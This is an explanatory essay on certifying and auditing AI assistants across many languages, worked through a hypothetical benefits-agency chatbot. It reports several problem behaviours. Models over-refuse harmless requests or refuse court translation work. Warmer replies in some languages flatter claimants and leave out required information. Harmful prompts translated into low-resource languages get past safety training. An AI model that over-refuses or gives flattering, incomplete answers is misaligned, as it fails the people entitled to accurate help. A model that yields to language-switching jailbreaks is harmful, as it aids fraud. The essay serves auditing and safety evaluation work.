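# Certifying and auditing AI systems that serve many languages

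## What it means to certify an AI service in many languages

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, and companies use these models to build chat services that answer in dozens of languages. To certify such a service, an accountable body formally declares that the service meets specified criteria within a specified scope. The scope is harder to define when the service works in many languages, because the model's refusals, errors and expressed values can change with the language of the conversation, and most evidence about its safety comes from English and a few other languages.

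A hypothetical national benefits agency runs an online assistant that explains who qualifies for housing support, child allowance and disability payments, and helps people fill in the forms. The agency rents the model from a developer, adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), and connects the model to the agency's own guidance. A menu on the start page offers 24 languages, from English, Spanish and Arabic to Somali and Tigrinya. The minister in charge has promised that the system refuses requests for help with fraud, and the agency wants someone to certify that it does.

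### Who answers for what

Four parties share the responsibility. The developer trains the model, which determines most of what the assistant can do and much of what it will refuse. The deployer, in this case the agency, builds the service. It picks the 24 languages, writes the system prompt and decides whether to test the assistant in Tigrinya before launch. The auditor checks the service against criteria. The regulator sets or enforces the criteria that the law imposes.

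*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a company as a developer if it trains models from scratch or significantly extends what a model can do, and notes that many companies only deploy or integrate what others have built. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a downstream company would be fully credible only if somebody had also audited the underlying model. The agency's certification therefore depends on an audit of the developer's model. That audit alone would not cover the agency's own prompt, documents and choice of languages, and Brundage and colleagues want deployment-level assessments added for high-risk settings. The EU's AI Act defines the roles slightly differently. According to the glossary of the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, anyone who integrates a model into an AI system is a "downstream provider" under the Act, even if the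 model comes from another company. The agency could therefore count as a provider although it built no model.

The examiner's relationship to the provider and the user also matters. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the vocabulary of testing and certification, distinguishes three positions. A first party provides the thing being examined, a second party has a user's interest in it, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in it. The agency is a second party when it tests the model it rents and a first party when it tests its own assistant. A consultant who works on the agency's behalf and under its control has the same position as the agency. Someone must also vouch for the auditor. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that an auditing or certifying organisation is competent, impartial and consistent.

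### Audit, certification and safety case

An audit is an examination of a system against stated criteria, by its developer, a deployer or an outside party. Some authors use the term more narrowly, such as Brundage and colleagues, who reserve "frontier AI auditing" for examinations by third parties with deep access to a developer's non-public information. Under any of these definitions, the examiner needs the criteria before starting, as ISO/IEC states explicitly. "Refuses requests for help with fraud" is too vague to be a criterion, because the auditor also needs to know which kinds of fraud count, what share of requests the system must refuse, and in which languages.

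Certification is the formal statement that may follow. In ISO/IEC terms, only a third party can certify; a provider that issues the same statement about its own product makes a declaration. Every such statement has a scope, and the body that issued it can suspend it for part of that scope or withdraw it entirely. Partial suspension is useful for a service in many languages. After a serious incident in Somali, the certifier could suspend the agency's certificate for Somali and leave it in force for the other 23 languages, provided that the certificate listed the languages it covered.

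A certificate also needs to make clear whether it covers an organisation's management of AI or the AI product itself. An organisation can already seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, and UKAS, the British accreditation service, is developing accreditation for the bodies that grant it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that an audit under that standard checks whether management processes exist, so the agency could pass with an assistant that nobody had tried in Tigrinya. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) left product certification out of its scope and observed that technical standards for AI systems are still developing.

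Certificates can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer adjusts the model or users change their habits, and they want each conclusion to include the conditions under which it holds. If the developer replaces the model behind the benefits assistant, the old results no longer describe the current system in any of its 24 languages. EU law calls a large enough change a "substantial modification". The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* covers changes outside the provider's initial assessment that affect compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

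A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Safety engineers have long used the technique, and the standard definition, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), ties safety to "a given application in a given operating environment". In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK's AI safety institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues reduce a safety case to three components: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) have the developer write the case and an evaluator, such as a regulator, assess it. They also define the system broadly, to include the models, the surrounding software and the people who review flagged outputs. For the benefits assistant, the system would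 include the staff who handle complaints, and the safety case would cover whether any of them reads Somali.

Each of these may use a benchmark score, but none of them is one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a score is a measurement. The score becomes a finding when an auditor compares it with a criterion, and evidence in a safety case when somebody argues that it bears on the claim. A score alone has no required level or scope of valid use, and nobody is obliged to retract it when things change.

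### What the usual rates measure

Safety tests often report two rates. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful test requests to which the model replies without facilitating the harm. The over-refusal rate is the share of acceptable requests that the model declines. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports both in its system card (an account of a model's tests and safeguards) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its testers sent Fable 5.1 prompts from 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. With no system prompt, the overall harmless response rate was 94.67% and the over-refusal rate was 0%. On claude.ai, the company's consumer chat service, a system prompt with safety instructions raised the harmless response rate to 99.53% and the over-refusal rate to 0.34%.

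The same model has different rates in different products, and neither pair of rates applies to a deployer that writes its own system prompt. The rates also depend on the grading rule. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative. In one scenario, the model refused to name a drug dose for injection but explained how to inject more safely. Graders flagged such replies for the procedural detail, even when the replies discouraged drug use. A laxer rule would have passed more of the same replies and so produced a higher rate.

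The agency needs both rates. An assistant that refused everything would have a perfect harmless response rate, but it would be useless to a woman with a legitimate question that touches on fraud, such as what to do about a month's wages she forgot to declare. A model could also do well on both rates in a language it handles badly, because a garbled reply that gives a fraudster no help counts as harmless, and a confidently wrong reply to an honest claimant doesn't count as a refusal. For a benefits service, the accuracy of the answers therefore has to be certified separately.

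Few testers can pay people to read thousands of replies in 24 languages, so many use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's replies. The judge must also be proficient in the language it grades. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, advises validating judges separately for each language before relying on them.

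A deployed service may also include a guard model, a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The rates above come from tests without the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in production. When safety weakens outside English, the Frontier Model Forum considers it unclear whether the model, the classifiers or both are the cause, and it recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. Without separate tests, the agency would not know whether to repair the model, the classifiers or both.

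### A claim for every language

The minister's sentence doesn't mention any language, so people will assume it covers every language, or at least every language on the service's menu. Brundage and colleagues call the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what the auditor undertook to check the "expectations gap". A Tigrinya speaker who sees a certificate on the start page has no reason to suspect that the testing covered French but not Tigrinya.

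Writing the claim out removes the ambiguity. Let L be the set of languages in which the assistant answers, and S the set of settings in which people use it: say, an open web chat, and a logged-in version that can read the claimant's file. Let H(ℓ, s) be the harmless response rate for fraud requests in language ℓ and setting s. With an invented threshold of 98%, the promise becomes:

H(ℓ, s) ≥ 98% for every language ℓ in L and every setting s in S.

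The claim covers every pair, so a single failing pair makes it false, however good the others are. A claim about the average is far weaker. Suppose Tigrinya accounts for 0.5% of the fraud requests. If the assistant handles half of these safely and 99% of those in every other language, its overall rate is about 98.8%. That clears the threshold, even though the assistant helps with half of the fraud requests in Tigrinya.

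With three properties (harmless responses, over-refusal and accuracy), 24 languages and two settings, the agency has 144 separate claims to make, each of which may be true, false or unmeasured. If it had rented Claude Fable 5.1, the published rates would settle none of them, because at most seven of the languages would match and neither of Anthropic's two configurations is a benefits assistant. The rates are still relevant evidence, but someone has to make the case that they apply to the agency's own service. Skipping that step is what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an assessor treats a partial unit of analysis as enough to judge the whole.

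There is no settled way to make the argument. Buhl and colleagues list two open problems of safety cases that bear on it: how to specify the top-level claim and how far evaluations generalise. The agency faces both at once, because it must decide which languages its claim covers and how far a result in one language applies to others.

### Served, supported and tested languages

The phrase "available in 24 languages" obscures the difference between officially supported, served and tested languages. Officially supported languages are those the deployer vouches for, here the 24 on the menu. Served languages are all those in which users can get answers from the deployed system, whether officially supported or not. Tested languages are those in which somebody has measured the property in question.

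The languages an AI service supports can differ widely from those it has been tested in, and different tests can cover different languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for companies that build on its models, says Claude works in most world languages that use standard characters from Unicode, the common encoding for the world's scripts. The guide gives knowledge-test scores for 15 languages, including English. In Yoruba, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% of its English score and Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0%. These are good results, but they don't measure whether the models refuse harmful requests. The Fable 5.1 system card reports tests of harmful requests in seven languages. Yoruba is not among them, but Russian is, even though it has no score in the guide's table. Calling a language "tested" therefore means little without saying what was tested. Anthropic tells deployers to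 test any language that matters to their use.

The benefits assistant's served set is certainly larger than its language menu. A claimant who types in Oromo will probably get an answer of some kind, because nothing stops the model from giving one. The agency could instruct the model to reply only in the language chosen from the menu, but that would control only the output, and the model would still process messages in any language. To shrink the served set, the agency would have to detect and reject messages in languages not on the menu, and then test the detector.

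Even people who use one of the 24 languages on the menu do not always write in a single language and its usual script. Some spell Arabic in Latin letters, and some code-switch, mixing two or more languages, dialects or scripts in one message or conversation. The Frontier Model Forum lists both habits among the ways attackers get past safeguards, but many honest claimants write like this too.

### Why training can leave behaviour uneven

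A high-resource language has plenty of text and annotated data for training and testing models, while a low-resource language has little of either. Even a language with tens of millions of speakers can be low-resource. A model first learns from a huge body of text in which some languages are far more common than others, and it becomes better at the common ones. The developer then trains it to decline harmful requests, using examples of such requests and good replies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this safety training rarely happens outside English, and where it does, it covers only a handful of high-resource languages. In every other language, the model has to generalize from examples in the languages covered. It may refuse a question in Somali about forging a payslip if it has learned to process the question much as it would the English version. If it can understand the Somali well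 enough to answer but doesn't connect the question with what it learned to refuse, it will explain how to forge the payslip. Guard models trained mainly on text in a few languages can miss the same request for a similar reason.

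## How safety behaviour and values change with language

An auditor of the benefits assistant would have to look for four kinds of difference between its languages. The assistant might refuse to explain in English how to forge a payslip but explain it in Somali. It might refuse to help honest claimants more often in Tigrinya than in French. Its answers might be incoherent or invented in some languages. And it might encourage a claimant who writes in Hindi but correct one who asks the same thing in Russian. Each difference needs its own test, and some differences in tone may be appropriate.

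### Harmful help in one language, refusal in another

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages, which got them past a widely used model's safeguards 79% of the time, up from under 1%. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, identifies the model as GPT-4 and puts the rate for high-resource languages below 15%. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to elicit harmful content, even when users weren't attacking the model. Developers have long since replaced the models in these experiments.

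*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) adds each model's lowest score to a 2024 table of average harmlessness scores across ten languages. ChatGPT had a better average than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a worse lowest score (62.6 against 70.1), so a certifier would have preferred ChatGPT if it went by the average and PaLM-2 if it went by the worst language. Vicuna, an open model, averaged 69.3 but scored 18.4 in Bengali.

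Newer experiments still find large gaps in some models. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that several families of models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in a middle tier and 43.9% in low-resource languages. Because a model that barely understands a language might respond oddly to every request, the researchers counted refusals of harmless requests separately. In low-resource languages, the models often complied with harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, which suggests that the failure was specific to refusal.

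The researchers then checked whether the models still represented harmful and harmless requests differently. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, and some models had a high AUC but a low refusal rate in the same language. The internal signal was weaker in low-resource languages but still present. A model can therefore distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one and still comply with it. For the agency, this means that a model's good comprehension of Somali is not evidence that it will refuse harmful requests in Somali.

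### Separating the causes of an unsafe reply

Suppose an AI assistant gives unsafe replies to 5% of test requests in English and 12% in Swahili. This model in particular may be weaker in Swahili, Swahili may be difficult for every model, or a few of the Swahili prompts may be badly translated. Each cause needs a different fix, and an auditor can't identify the cause from the two percentages alone.

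*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory to try to separate these causes. In educational testing, this method estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions from the pupils' right and wrong answers. Here the test-takers are language models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a right answer is a safe reply.

The prompts came from MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages, from English and Chinese to Swahili and Javanese. Zhang and colleagues ran 61 model configurations from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families and collected ten replies to every prompt in every language, about 1.9 million in all. GPT-5.2 graded each reply from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (clear refusal), and a 4 or 5 counted as safe. For model j, prompt i and language L, the chance of a safe reply is then:

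P(safe) = σ( αᵢ [ (θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols have these meanings:

- θⱼ is the model's general safety, whatever the language.
- δⱼL is the amount by which this model is safer or less safe in language L.
- βᵢ is the difficulty of the prompt in English.
- γL is the extra difficulty of language L for all models and prompts.
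- τᵢL is the extra difficulty of this one prompt in this one language, after everything else.
- αᵢ is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero there. In an invented example, a prompt has α = 2 and β = −0.5, and a model has θ = 1. The bracket is then 1.5 in English, and the chance of a safe reply is σ(3), or 95%. If Swahili is somewhat harder for all models (γ = 0.3) and this model is somewhat weaker in it (δ = −0.2), the chance falls to 88%. If this prompt also has τ = 1.5 in Swahili, the chance falls to 27%. An auditor who saw only the 27% might ask the developer to retrain the model, even though most of the drop came from one badly translated sentence.

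The replies alone don't determine all these values. If γ for Swahili rose by 0.1 and every τ for Swahili fell by 0.1, the predictions would stay the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose as anchors the 40 prompts that behaved most alike in English and the other languages, and assumed that their τ was close to zero. They also assumed that most other τ values were small unless the data strongly indicated otherwise. γ and δ can offset each other in a similar way, and the anchors don't prevent this. The conclusion about whether Swahili is hard or all the models are weak in it therefore depends partly on the statistical model's other assumptions.

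The prompt-specific gaps were most common in the two lowest-resource languages. In Javanese, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder than in English even after allowing for the language's general effect. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps clustered in physical harms such as theft and weapons.

Some of the most extreme gaps came from translation errors in the test. In Bengali, a request to "hot-wire" a car became a request to warm one up, and a question about selling drugs to children became one about selling medicine. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations and found noticeable problems or worse in 11% of them. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so bad translations account for some outliers but not for most of the pattern.

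The method rests on several assumptions that an auditor would have to recheck on new data. It gives each model a single value for general safety, which makes sense only if a model that refuses one kind of harm tends to refuse others. That held clearly on MultiJail but only just on XSafety, a second set of prompts. Anchor selection can also fail when many prompts have real gaps in the same direction. In a simulation where half of them did, 60% of the chosen anchors were bad, which is worse than picking at random. Failure rates also depend on which model does the grading. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded a sample instead of GPT-5.2, GPT-4o mini's failure rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%.

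The model also does not measure two of the auditor's four differences. The analysis excluded incoherent, irrelevant and missing replies (0.7% of the total) as if they were missing at random. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 supposedly harmful prompts as benign or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card. Refusing to answer that question still counts as safe behaviour.

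When Zhang and colleagues hid all the data for one language, the fitted model still predicted which replies in it would be safe, with an average AUC of 0.875. This looks encouraging for languages that nobody has tested. But AUC measures ranking, so the method could rank an unseen language's prompts correctly by difficulty and still be far off about how many of them the assistant would fail.

### Small gaps and reversed ones

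Zhang and colleagues found the highest failure rate in English, rather than in a low-resource language, in 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude ones. The Grok models gave unsafe replies 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often showed the expected pattern of failing most in a low-resource language, either Swahili or Javanese.

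The 22 configurations aren't all independent, because the full set of 61 came from only 16 models, each run at up to four randomness settings. With one configuration per model, English was the worst language for six of the 16. Most of the models were small or fast versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

A model might look safe in Javanese because it didn't understand the question, so Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's replies for signs of incomprehension and found them in about 2%. With those replies removed, Grok was still 6 to 9 percentage points less safe in English than in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. This reversal also appeared on XSafety, which was translated in a different way, and it affected some model families and not others. If it arose only because prompts written in English work best in English, it should have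 affected all of them. Zhang and colleagues don't know what causes it.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) used 2,693 prompts to measure how refusals changed with the language of a prompt's components, and found mostly small effects for two high-resource languages. Across four models, the estimates ranged from 0.5 to 13.7 percentage points for Spanish and from −0.5 to 5.3 for Chinese. In the two models of the main experiment, none of the four estimates was distinguishable from zero after correction for multiple tests. The 13.7-point estimate came from a Mistral model, which also refused least often when the whole prompt was in English. These results are good evidence for Spanish and Chinese, but refusals may change quite differently in a low-resource language such as Tigrinya.

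*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tests larger models and covers 18 languages. Its multilingual part measures how well five models judge whether prompts and replies are safe. It does not grade the models' own replies to users, so it is relevant mainly if the agency uses such a model as a guard or an LLM judge. The F1 scores combine the share of unsafe items a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect judge scores 1.

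Scores varied little between languages on PolyGuardPrompt, a general safety test with about 29,000 prompts in 17 languages. GPT-5.2 scored between 0.84 and 0.88 in every language, and Gemini 3 Pro between 0.83 and 0.90. On ML-Bench, which covers 13 languages and is based on the regulations of countries where they are spoken, GPT-5.2's scores for prompts ranged from 0.74 in Japanese to 0.91 in Arabic and Portuguese. Doubao 1.8 ranged from 0.20 in Hindi to 0.45 in Chinese.

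Ma and colleagues attribute the spread to a divide between high-resource languages and the rest, but their results fit this poorly. GPT-5.2 scored lowest on Japanese prompts, although Japanese has plenty of text. In Arabic, it tied for its best score on prompts but for its worst on replies, at 0.55. ML-Bench follows different regulations in different languages, so a low score may also mean that one country's items are harder to judge.

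Which language a model is safer in can even depend on the test. Ma and colleagues also tried attacks on the models' own replies, and under one of them Grok 4.1 Fast stayed safe 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues tested versions of the same model and found the Grok family least safe in English. An auditor therefore can't treat English results as an upper limit on safety, or assume that a gap found with one kind of test will run in the same direction on another.

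### Refusing honest requests and answering nonsense

Some real models resemble an assistant that is safe only because it refuses everything. According to *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), attacks on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, almost never succeed, but the model refuses many harmless requests in every language tested.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested the safety of ten models in 12 South Asian languages. Researchers wrote 500 prompts in English on subjects such as caste, religion and health rumours, and native speakers translated them. A quarter of the prompts were harmless controls, such as a question about the capital of Kerala. Each model responded to all 6,000 translated prompts, and GPT-4o labelled the 60,000 replies as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous.

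Mistral 7B refused 77 of the 125 harmless prompts (61.6%) in Punjabi and 30.4% of them in Bengali. Llama 4, a newer model, refused 23.2% in Telugu. These were the highest refusal rates, while Grok-3 and GPT-4o mini had the lowest.

Unsafe replies were similarly uneven across models. Overall, 18.7% of replies were unsafe, but about half of those came from Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5, two small older models. Grok-3 gave unsafe replies 1.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 2.6%, so the overall share is a poor guide for anyone deploying a more capable model.

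Pattnayak and Chowdhuri give most prominence to another result, that only 12.8% of prompts received the same label in all 12 languages. They conclude that identical prompts lead to different safety judgements nearly 90% of the time. This is less bad than it sounds, because requiring all 12 labels to match can produce very low agreement even when consistency is fairly high. Their separate consistency scores for individual models run from 58% to 85%. If each reply independently had an 85% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only 14% of the time (0.85¹²).

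The labels also overlap. A reply counts as "safe" if it is harmless or contains an appropriate refusal, but a clear refusal counts as "refusal". A model that declines to explain shoplifting in Hindi and discourages it in Odia may get different labels for two acceptable replies. An auditor who wants to know about fraud needs to count the prompts that got help in some languages but not in others, and the 12.8% figure does not give that count.

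Incoherent replies are harder to count because they can be mistaken for safe ones. In IndicSafe, 53.8% of Qwen 1.5's replies in Odia were ambiguous, as were 38.2% of those from Cohere's Command A. Part of this may be due to Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's limit of 200 tokens per reply. Tokens are the word fragments in which models produce text, and models often need more of them for a sentence in Odia than for the same sentence in Hindi. One of their examples of an ambiguous reply is a Kannada answer that breaks off before stating a position.

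*TukaBench* (2026), a test for African languages, separately counts replies that miss the question or make no sense, which it calls deflection. In English and six African languages, models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts. The languages differed more clearly in deflection, which was more common in the African languages than in English. On harmful prompts, Igbo had much more deflection than Chichewa, although the test places both in its lowest resource tier. A nonsensical reply to a harmful request does no immediate damage, but a later version of the model may understand the request well enough to help. Nonsensical replies to harmless questions, such as a claimant's question about child allowance, make the service useless to the person asking.

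A request can also involve more than one language. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tested translations between German, French, Italian and English, and varied the language of the source text, the translation and the instruction separately. Llama and GPT-OSS refused some of the work, while Llama, Apertus and Gemma added disclaimers. A court interpreter who did either would be failing at the job. The benefits assistant also has to handle three languages at once when a son writes in English to ask for an Arabic letter to be translated into Somali for his mother. A promise about "language ℓ" therefore has to specify whether ℓ is the language of the source text, the translation or the instruction.

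Invented answers are the easiest to miss with tests like these. IndicSafe counts factually wrong replies as unsafe, so its totals don't separate a false rule about welfare benefits from advice on how to hurt someone. A deflection measure would not catch the false rule if the answer was fluent and on topic. If the assistant gave a Tigrinya speaker an income limit for housing support that was 200 euros too low, only someone who knows the rule and reads Tigrinya would notice.

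### Shifts in expressed values

When a question has no single correct answer, a model's reply reflects some values over others. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, measured these values in 309,815 claude.ai conversations involving subjective tasks. The sample covered three Claude models and 20 languages, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.

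Anthropic took 3,307 values from earlier research and grouped them by hand into 339. Claude labelled each of the 339 as present or absent in each conversation. A statistical procedure identified values that tend to appear together and reduced the labels to four axes: deference against caution, warmth against rigour, depth against brevity, and candour against execution (a focus on results and a polished answer). The analysis controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so that a difference between Hindi and Russian wouldn't simply reflect what people ask in the two languages.

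Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it affirmed the user's ideas more and used more humour. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most candid about its own errors in Dutch. Of the four axes, warmth and candour varied most between languages. Deference against caution, the axis closest to safety, was among the more stable, although Claude was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English.

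The four axes capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's expressed values, and languages could differ in the remaining 85% in ways this analysis would miss. The labelling is also a weakness, because Claude both wrote the replies and decided which values they expressed. If Claude is more likely to label a reply as warm when it contains the polite forms that Hindi requires, some of the difference between languages comes from the labelling. The controls have the same weakness, since Claude also identified the users' values and tasks. The results are still useful because they come from many real conversations, but an auditor would want native speakers to relabel a sample in each language.

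Direct questions can produce sharper differences. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a small experiment published online, asked two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and its mini version) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Opus 4.6) to score topics from 0 to 100 for their importance and benefit to society. Each model scored each topic 20 times in each of four languages. Scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion were generally lower in Arabic, and those for religion were generally higher. Scores for democracy, free speech and gender equality were comparatively stable across languages. Sonnet 4.6 in Hindi was the only combination of model and language that refused all 20 times.

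The larger models' scores varied more between languages than the smaller models', but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A number from 0 to 100 is also an unusual way to express a view on abortion, and few users ask for one. The experiment shows that language can still change recent models' answers to blunt questions about values. This doesn't mean the models hold a settled set of values for each language, and the paper doesn't claim that they do.

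### Faults and proper adaptation

Some differences in safety behaviour between languages are desirable. Yong and colleagues point out that content that is harmless in one culture can be deeply offensive in another. In South-East Asia, "banana" can be an insult for a person of Asian descent who has supposedly adopted Western values. A vulgar Chinese word can be either an insult or praise for someone's talent. A filter that applied English judgements would let "banana" through as an insult and might block the Chinese word when it was meant as praise.

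Other differences have a cultural explanation that doesn't excuse them. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to review 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps between languages, and the speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One was a Bengali request for a named American's Social Security number. Some countries have no exact equivalent of that number, which might explain why models refuse the request less reliably in Bengali. But the American faces the same risk of identity theft as if the request were in English. Protection should not depend on the language of a request when the harm to the person is the same.

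Language is also a poor guide to what a user believes or where the user lives. The benefits assistant's Arabic-speaking claimants live in the agency's country and have the same entitlements as everyone else there. Some of them are gay and want to know whether they can claim together with a partner. The lower Arabic scores for homosexuality may reflect views common among Arabic speakers, but an assistant that becomes discouraging because a question is in Arabic treats the user as if they held those views, which they may not. Laws also differ between countries, and a German speaker may live in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. When the right answer depends on the law, the assistant should ask where the user lives.

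Forms of politeness are a better candidate for adaptation, because they are part of the language itself. Anyone replying in Hindi has to choose a level of formality that English doesn't mark, and the blunt tone of a good English answer might seem rude in Hindi. Anthropic accepts that Claude may follow different conversational norms in different languages, and says it doesn't yet know how much of this variation is desirable. Its constitution, which sets out the values it wants Claude to have, doesn't specify how those values should vary by language.

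Tone becomes a problem when it changes what the user learns. In Anthropic's example, feedback on a business plan in Hindi and in Russian leaves the two owners with different impressions of its quality. In the benefits assistant, two claimants, one writing in Hindi and the other in Russian, might ask whether their appeals are ready to send when both have left out a medical certificate. The Hindi reply can be warmer than the Russian one, but the difference is a fault if the Hindi reply praises the appeal and doesn't mention the certificate, because the claimant may lose money she was entitled to.

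An auditor can test for this by giving the assistant the same file in both languages and having bilingual readers check whether each reply mentions the certificate. The agency has to decide beforehand what must stay the same, such as eligibility rules, amounts, deadlines, warnings and refusals to help with fraud. Greetings, formality and length can vary, and people who speak the language should help decide how much.

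## Which languages to test, and how many prompts each needs

Every comparison between the assistant's languages takes time from people who can read them, so the agency has to choose which languages to test and how many prompts to send in each. The choice of languages depends on who uses the assistant in them and who might abuse it, and the number of prompts depends on how strong a claim the agency wants to make.

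### Criteria for choosing languages

The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief notes that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 spoken languages. The brief is about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its criteria for choosing languages also suit a benefits assistant. The criteria are the number of speakers, the diversity of language families and scripts, low-resource status, threat activity in the region, and how likely attackers are to exploit weak coverage.

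For a deployer, the number of speakers is only a stand-in for actual use. Hindi has far more speakers worldwide than Tigrinya, but an agency may have more claimants who speak Tigrinya, and its interpreter bookings would show this better than a table of world languages. Chat logs are less reliable than bookings, because people who get poor answers in Tigrinya may switch to English or call instead, and the agency could mistake the small number of Tigrinya chats for low demand.

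Family and script matter because related languages may behave alike. A test in French, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian covers only one branch of one family and one alphabet. Somali shares that alphabet but belongs to a different family, while Tigrinya is related to Arabic but has a different script. Researchers often call their selections "typologically diverse", meaning the languages differ in structure. Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and Schlichtkrull (2024), in *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*, found that the actual diversity of such selections varied considerably. Their systematic sampling method consistently produced more diverse sets.

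In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the difference in accuracy between languages is accounted for by observable features such as script, family and distance from English. They ran seven open models on 15 accuracy benchmarks covering 63 languages. After allowing for the model and the benchmark, a language typically deviated from the average by 7.8 percentage points on tests of understanding and 8.8 on tests of reasoning. The observable features accounted for 79% of that variance on understanding and 92% on reasoning.

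Predictions from language features are not precise enough to replace testing in most languages. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical error can be large even when most of the variance is explained. Here it is about 3.6 points for understanding and 2.5 for reasoning, which is too much for a claim about failure rates of 1% or 2%. Accuracy is also an imperfect guide to safety. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.70 between models' accuracy in ten languages and their rates of unsafe replies. English was the safest language for the open models but one of the least safe for Claude Sonnet. Language features can help the agency decide how to spread its tests across languages, but they can't show that a particular language is safe.

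The agency's own investigators can assess threat activity, as they may know which languages people use to sell forged payslips or share advice on making false claims.

### Three coverage tiers

A coverage tier is a group of languages that must all receive the same depth of testing. The Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers. High-priority languages would get the full range of evaluations, a second group would get basic ones, and low-resource languages would get a minimum safety floor and targeted research funding. The Forum's brief doesn't specify how many languages belong in each tier or how many prompts a basic evaluation needs, so evaluators have to decide both.

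The criteria can also conflict. The brief lists low-resource status as a reason to cover a language, but it also lists available resources as a criterion for the top tier. An evaluator who gave the second criterion much weight would do the most testing where testing is easiest. Tigrinya would then end up in the bottom tier because it has little data, even though its lack of data is the reason to worry about it.

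The agency might put its eight most-used languages in the top tier, the other 16 on the menu in the middle tier, and Oromo and the other languages it serves in the bottom tier. This plan would be reasonable for testing the accuracy of answers about housing support, but poor for testing whether the system refuses to help with fraud. The Forum wants broader coverage for adversarial tests because attackers can exploit any language, even one that few people use with the system.

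### Honest users and attackers

Let F(ℓ) be the assistant's failure rate in language ℓ, and w(ℓ) the share of requests that arrive in that language. Two summaries are then possible:

usage-weighted failure rate = Σ w(ℓ) F(ℓ)

worst-language failure rate = the largest F(ℓ)

If the agency multiplies the weighted failure rate for honest questions by the number of such questions it receives in a month, it gets the expected number of bad answers. If more people write in Spanish than in Tigrinya, halving the failure rate in Spanish prevents more bad answers than halving an equal rate in Tigrinya. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) combines reliability estimates in a similar way, with weights that depend on how people will use the system. The agency still needs a minimum standard for each language, because the weighted rate can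 hide failures in a rarely used language.

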